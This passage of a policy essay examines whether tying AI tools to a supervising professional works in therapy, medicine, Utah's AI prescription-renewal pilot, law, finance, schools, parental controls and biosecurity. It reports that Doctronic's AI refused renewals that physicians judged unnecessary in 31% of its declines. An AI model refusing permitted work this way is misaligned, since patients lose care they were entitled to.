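Venezuela had less success when it began requiring prescriptions for three classes of antibiotics in 2006 but not for the others. Jacobs and colleagues report that total sales didn't fall and that sales of penicillins, which were still available without a prescription, rose. Weak enforcement may be part of the reason, but some buyers may have switched to whatever was easiest to get. Users who reach the limit of an AI tool could likewise continue the conversation with ChatGPT.

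The boundary is also harder to enforce in a conversation than in a pharmacy, where a pharmacist can keep combined pills behind the counter. A chatbot that offers everyone help with sleep must detect when a user says they sleep badly because the neighbours are sending them messages through the wall, or because they have stopped taking lithium. If it misses such signs, the user gets a restricted function without supervision, but if it is too cautious, it will refuse many people who only need help with sleep.

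Responding to a crisis is among the riskiest things an AI tool does, but a company can't restrict it to supervised users, because anyone may mention suicide while asking about something else. The version open to everyone would need to respond at least as well as the supervised one, often without a therapist to alert.

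## Does the idea work for other high-risk uses of AI?

Doctors, lawyers, financial advisers and teachers could supervise a client's use of AI much as a therapist can with Grow Therapy's coach. How well this would work in each field depends on five conditions:

- **Relationship.** The user already deals with a professional.
- **Duration.** The relationship lasts as long as the user needs the tool.
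- **Knowledge.** The professional knows things about the user that help in judging what the AI tells them.
- **Time to act.** The professional can step in before harm occurs.
- **Availability.** Most people who need the tool have such a professional.

Availability determines how many people the restriction shuts out, and therefore how much good it must do to be worthwhile. The other four conditions determine whether supervision can protect the people who get the tool.

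The idea only partly works for talking therapy. A therapist usually knows the client well but may not see a dangerous message in time, and about half of American adults with a mental illness get no treatment in a given year.

### General medicine

Primary care comes closer to meeting all five conditions. Many patients stay with one practice for years, the practice holds their records, and most complaints leave hours or days to correct a mistake. Restricting a tool to patients with a primary care provider would still exclude many people. Estimates of the share of American adults without one range from about 10% to 25%, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

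In the Boston study of AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, physicians watched all 100 conversations live and never had to stop one. AMIE also gave each patient a list of possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. Ninety-eight patients attended their appointments, and eight weeks later physicians searched their records for the final diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues report that AMIE had ranked it first in 56% of cases, in its top three in 75%, and somewhere on its list in 90%.

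Other clinicians rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans against those of the doctors who saw the patients, without knowing who had written which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, though the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

The doctors being compared with AMIE could read its list of diagnoses beforehand, so they weren't working alone. They could also examine the patient, which AMIE couldn't. In 57% of the 44 visits for which doctors confirmed reading AMIE's material, they said it had probably or definitely changed what they did. The quality of the doctors' plans may therefore be partly due to AMIE.

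The supervising physicians spoke up about a conversation three times: once to check for an emergency that the patient turned out not to have, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's mistake of treating a past operation as upcoming. This was useful, but a physician who watches a whole chat and then talks to the patient could have taken the medical history themselves. The study had no unsupervised group, so it can't show whether supervision that takes less of a physician's time would have been as safe.

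To get access, patients of the practice also needed a laptop or desktop computer and had to have English as their main language. Two people had to leave the study when their chats turned to a pregnancy or a mental health problem, both of which the researchers had excluded. Their stated reasons for booking hadn't revealed this, so a clinic that grants access based on the stated complaint will sometimes admit patients it meant to exclude.

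### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing an AI tool with a much looser connection to a professional. Since January 2026, residents have been able to ask a chatbot from the company Doctronic to renew a prescription for any of about 190 common drugs. The state temporarily relaxed its rules to allow this. The chatbot can't prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

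A patient must therefore have had a prescriber at some point, but that prescriber needn't know about the chatbot. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, patients can get only a limited number of renewals before they must see a clinician licensed in Utah. This is a stronger safeguard than a one-off prescription but a weaker one than tethered access.

Doctronic provides the supervision itself. In the first phase, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, which is human-in-the-loop oversight. In the second phase, the AI can send renewals straight to the pharmacist, and the company plans to check 10% of cases.

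Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review each recommendation agreed 91% of the time. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved in 97% of cases. When the AI declined to renew, physicians considered it too cautious 31% of the time.

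For every 100 requests, that means about two renewals that neither physician approved and about nine unnecessary refusals, so most of the mistakes were overly cautious. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they relied on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a new symptom, the reviewers might not have known about it either. The state has since started an independent review.

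Each group of drugs can move to the second phase once the company has filled 250 prescriptions in that group, if the state approves. Even if none of the 250 led to serious harm, the true rate could still be about 1.2%.

Doctronic was still in the first phase in the summer of 2026. In July, the company expected to switch to fully automated renewals soon (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Its first term ran until October, and it could continue after that only if the state granted an extension. The state can grant up to two extensions of one year each.

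Utah has meanwhile widened the experiment. In *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, Vaidya (2026) reported in October that three new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the programme.

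One of the companies, Nolla Health, can use AI to diagnose mild acne and treat it with creams and gels. At first, two physicians must approve every prescription. Nolla can apply for lighter review only after the AI and the physicians agree at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases, and the AI misses none of the warning signs that should stop it.

### Utah considered requiring a patient's records

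The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected early. In an April letter, it called for the pilot's immediate suspension and complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made. The American College of Physicians (ACP) argued that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. A doctor may need to check symptoms, lab results and other medicines before deciding that a drug is still suitable.

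The state's AI office considered a rule that would have addressed part of this problem. The rule would have let Doctronic renew a prescription only if it obtained the patient's records from another provider or the patient accepted a free video appointment with a Doctronic clinician. The office acknowledged that such records matter most in managing a long-term illness.

The office still decided against the requirement. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and the office feared that the requirement would shut out rural patients and people between doctors. It also pointed out that pharmacists, telehealth companies and busy clinics already renew prescriptions without looking at a full record. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book the free appointment, and record why any patients decline.

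The argument that the rule would exclude patients without a doctor is weaker because they could have met the requirement by accepting the free appointment. The rule would have most affected people who didn't want to talk to a clinician. The office's reasons for rejecting it are stronger for low-risk drugs, where a full record adds less.

The office proposed much closer supervision for some riskier drugs. People taking certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, get only a 30-day supply at first and see a physician after about 90 days. A physician would then review them every six months. This would be close to ongoing care, while patients with simpler prescriptions would face fewer obstacles.

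According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, three months after launch the state had heard of no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefit. To learn whether easier renewal helps, Utah would need to check whether patients take their medicine more regularly and whether they see a doctor less often than they should.

### Law

A client who already has a lawyer is in a good position to use a supervised AI tool, because the lawyer knows the case's facts and deadlines and can usually correct a letter or court form before the client sends it. The AI could help the client put events in order or understand a contract, which would leave the lawyer more time for advice.

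Using AI through a lawyer may also help keep the conversation confidential. In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that attorney-client privilege didn't protect documents a defendant had created with Claude. The defendant had used Claude on his own initiative. Rakoff suggested the result might have been different if the defendant's lawyers had told him to use it, though he didn't have to decide that.

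Rules against the unauthorised practice of law already give developers a reason to involve a lawyer. American states generally let anyone publish legal information but reserve advice about a particular person's case for licensed lawyers. A chatbot can explain how eviction works, but its developer takes a legal risk if the chatbot tells a tenant which defence to use. The developer can reduce that risk by having a lawyer supervise the tool and take responsibility for the advice.

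Restricting legal AI tools to people with a lawyer would exclude most people who need legal help, because they don't have one. In 2022 the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated that low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Under such a restriction, a tenant facing eviction next week could have only a general-purpose chatbot to turn to.

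Some randomised evidence suggests that lawyers themselves improve outcomes. In *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (2013), Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy studied tenants facing eviction in a Massachusetts court. All the tenants could get limited help, such as assistance with forms, and the researchers randomly offered some of them full representation. About two-thirds of those offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. A companion study in another Massachusetts court found no clear difference, so the benefit may depend on the court, the lawyers or the kind of case.

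Neither study tested AI. Their results are a reason to give tenants lawyers, but they don't show that a tenant who has no lawyer is better off without an AI tool. They also suggest caution about brief supervision. A legal aid lawyer who spends 15 minutes checking a form that a tenant completed with AI could help many more people, but the tenants in the group that did worse also had help with forms.

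Legal aid pilots have mostly given AI to staff rather than clients. In a 2024 field study by Colleen Chien and Miriam Kim, most of the legal aid workers who tried generative AI said it made them more productive. This may allow an office to take on more clients. No published trial appears to have compared clients using the same legal AI with and without a lawyer.

### Finance

The United States regulates financial advice differently, by holding the company that gives it accountable. A company that gives personal investment advice for money must generally register as an investment adviser and act in its clients' best interests, but it can give the advice through software. Robo-advisers, which automatically choose and adjust a customer's investments, have operated this way for years without a human adviser for each customer. Customers don't have to show that they already have an adviser.

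An existing adviser could still improve an AI tool's suggestions, because the adviser may know that a client plans to buy a house next year or panicked during the last market crash. A retirement plan can wait for a meeting, but a client can sell shares or send money to a fraudster within minutes, before the adviser can step in. A tool that only gives advice can't prevent this, but one that places orders could delay large or unusual ones until the adviser has seen them.

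Availability is again the weakest point. In Britain, only about 9% of adults received regulated financial advice in the year to May 2024, according to the Financial Conduct Authority. To widen access, the regulator has allowed authorised firms since April 2026 to suggest options designed for groups of similar customers without assessing each person in full. This resembles the policy of restricting functions instead of people, because individual advice still requires more safeguards.

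There is evidence on older automated investment tools, but not on whether an adviser makes them safer. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi studied customers of an Indian brokerage in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (2019). Investors who had owned only a few stocks spread their money more widely after adopting the tool, and their investments did better. Those who already owned many stocks traded more, but their average returns did not improve. The customers chose whether to adopt the tool, so it may not explain all of the change. The results suggest that people with the least diversified investments, who may well have had little good advice, had the most to gain.

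### Education

Schools meet the conditions better than law or finance. Nearly every pupil has a teacher, who sees them for most of a year and knows what they struggle with. Poor teaching by an AI usually does harm slowly, so the teacher has time to notice. A tool available only through schools would still exclude adults learning alone and children who aren't in school.

Three randomised trials reported in 2026 studied AI tutors in places that already had teachers. In Sierra Leone, *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, 2026) tested Google's Guided Learning, which is meant to help students work through a problem. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khan Academy's practice exercises with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) gave students at a large American university access to a tutor built into their courses.

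| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | American university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,763 students in 48 maths classes | Students in 18 middle schools | 2,379 students taught by 30 instructors |
| How they got the AI | Teachers used it in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks | During daily remedial maths sessions | As part of their courses |

Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations in Sierra Leone, where teachers led the lessons, and by 0.06 to 0.08 over a school year in Tennessee. The trials can't show whether the teachers caused the bigger gain, because they randomly varied access to the AI, not the presence of a teacher. The comparison classes in Sierra Leone had their usual lessons with a teacher. The students in Tennessee and at the university also had teachers, so nobody used the same tutor without one.

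The trials also differed in almost everything else, including the students' ages, the software and the way researchers measured learning. In Tennessee, 96% of students tried Khanmigo, but the typical student messaged it on only a third of the days they practised. Students asked it for help in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The gains were similar to those from Khan Academy without AI, perhaps because students used the AI so little. More active teachers might have changed that, but we can't tell from the trial.

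The Sierra Leone result is also uncertain. Given the reported p-value of 0.029, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half a standard deviation. The analysis in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) included only 1,423 of the 1,763 students.

That review also covers two trials that did vary the guidance students received. In one, 95 undergraduates studied construction engineering. Those who used AI with a structured method for writing questions scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than students who had only lecture slides. Those who used AI without the method did about as well as the slides group. In the other, 572 students learned some Esperanto. Written advice on using ChatGPT to learn didn't help, and neither did ChatGPT itself. The guidance in both trials was a set of instructions, so the trials provide little evidence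 about guidance from teachers.

A British trial came closer to testing supervision by a professional. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, 2025) describes how human tutors checked every message that Google's AI drafted for students and could rewrite it before sending. They approved 76.4% of the drafts with tiny edits or none. The 165 students in the trial did at least as well with the supervised AI as with human tutors. But no students received the AI's drafts unchecked, so the trial can't show how much the tutors' corrections mattered.

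A trial could isolate the teacher's effect by comparing three groups, as in the experiment proposed for AI therapy: students whose teacher follows their conversations with the AI and discusses them in class, students who use the AI alone, and students who don't have access to it.

The research is growing fast enough to make this realistic. The Stanford AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 studies of cause and effect in November, up from 20 in March.

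### Parental controls

Parents can supervise a child's use of AI without a professional's involvement. Since September 2025, a parent and a teenager have been able to link their ChatGPT accounts. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as memory. Parents can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may alert them if it detects signs that the teenager is in serious distress.

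This resembles the version of tethered access in which a therapist knows about the tool but can't see the chats. A parent has some advantages over a therapist, such as being in the next room at midnight and noticing that a child has stopped eating or sleeping. But a parent may not recognise psychosis or know what to do about a suicidal message.

Some teenagers also turn to a chatbot because of their parents. Alerting a parent could put a child at risk if the parent is violent or would punish the child for being gay. A therapist has professional duties, including a duty to report abuse, but a parent may be the source of the danger. A system that alerts parents therefore needs another adult to contact in such cases, perhaps at a school or a child protection service.

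If linking a teenager's account to a parent's is optional, parental controls exclude few teenagers, but a teenager can decline the link or disconnect it later. If a company made linking compulsory, it would exclude teenagers whose parents are absent or unwilling, and some teenagers would use another chatbot instead. Most young people who ask a chatbot for mental health advice tell no one, so many might try to avoid a parent's supervision.

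### Biology and cybersecurity

Some AI systems can help a scientist study a dangerous virus or a security specialist find weaknesses in a company's software. The same abilities could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers. In these cases, the main danger is to other people, and the user may intend the harm.

A care relationship is the wrong safeguard for uses of AI that could harm strangers. It could give access to a criminal with an excellent therapist and deny it to a healthy virologist who has not seen a doctor for years. A therapist or doctor is also unlikely to know whether a question about a virus is routine research, and their duty is mainly to the patient rather than to the strangers at risk.

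Developers instead check the user's own credentials or institution. They may ask for proof of identity, confirm that the person works for a real laboratory or security team, and ask what the work is for. Approved users get help that the ordinary version refuses. OpenAI introduced such a programme for cybersecurity, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Companies that make synthetic DNA similarly check orders for dangerous sequences and vet the customers who place them.

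An institution can add continuing oversight. A university laboratory may have a safety committee and an employer who can discipline staff. The developer can also watch for misuse and withdraw access. As with tethered access, someone is responsible for the user over time, but the institution's job is to hold the user accountable, and it doesn't need to know anything about the user's health.

Credential checks can exclude independent security researchers and scientists at small or poorly known institutions, including many in poorer countries. They can also fail if someone steals an approved account or a trusted employee turns malicious. Still, as with antibiotics, a rule that protects other people can be worthwhile even if most of the people it excludes would have done no harm. The argument for such a rule is weaker if the people it excludes can get equally dangerous help from another model.

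### How the fields compare

The table applies the five conditions to each field. The judgements in the last column are about requiring a professional (or, for parental controls, a parent) for every user.

| Field | Relationship | Duration | Knowledge | Time to act | Availability | Does a universal requirement fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking therapy | Yes, for people in treatment | Often shorter than the need | Strong | From minutes to months | Poor | Only for higher-risk users or functions |
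| Diagnosis in primary care | Usually with a practice | Often years | Strong, with records | Usually hours or days | Fairly good | Fairly well |
| Prescription renewal | A past prescriber, who may no longer be involved | Often unclear | Limited without records | Good if someone approves each renewal | Fairly good | For riskier drugs |
| Law | Only for people with a lawyer | Usually the length of the case | Strong | Usually good before filing | Poor | Poorly |
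| Finance | Only for people with an adviser | Often years | Strong | Good for plans, poor for instant transactions | Poor | Poorly |
| School education | Nearly always | Usually a school year | Strong on learning | Usually good | Good for pupils, poor for other learners | Fairly well |
| Parental controls | Usually, with a parent | Until adulthood | Strong on the child, weak on illness | Often good at home | Good, but unsafe for some children | As an option, with another adult available |
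| Biology and cybersecurity | A care relationship is irrelevant | Irrelevant | A carer usually lacks it | A carer is unlikely to see misuse | Irrelevant | No, because credential checks suit the risk better |
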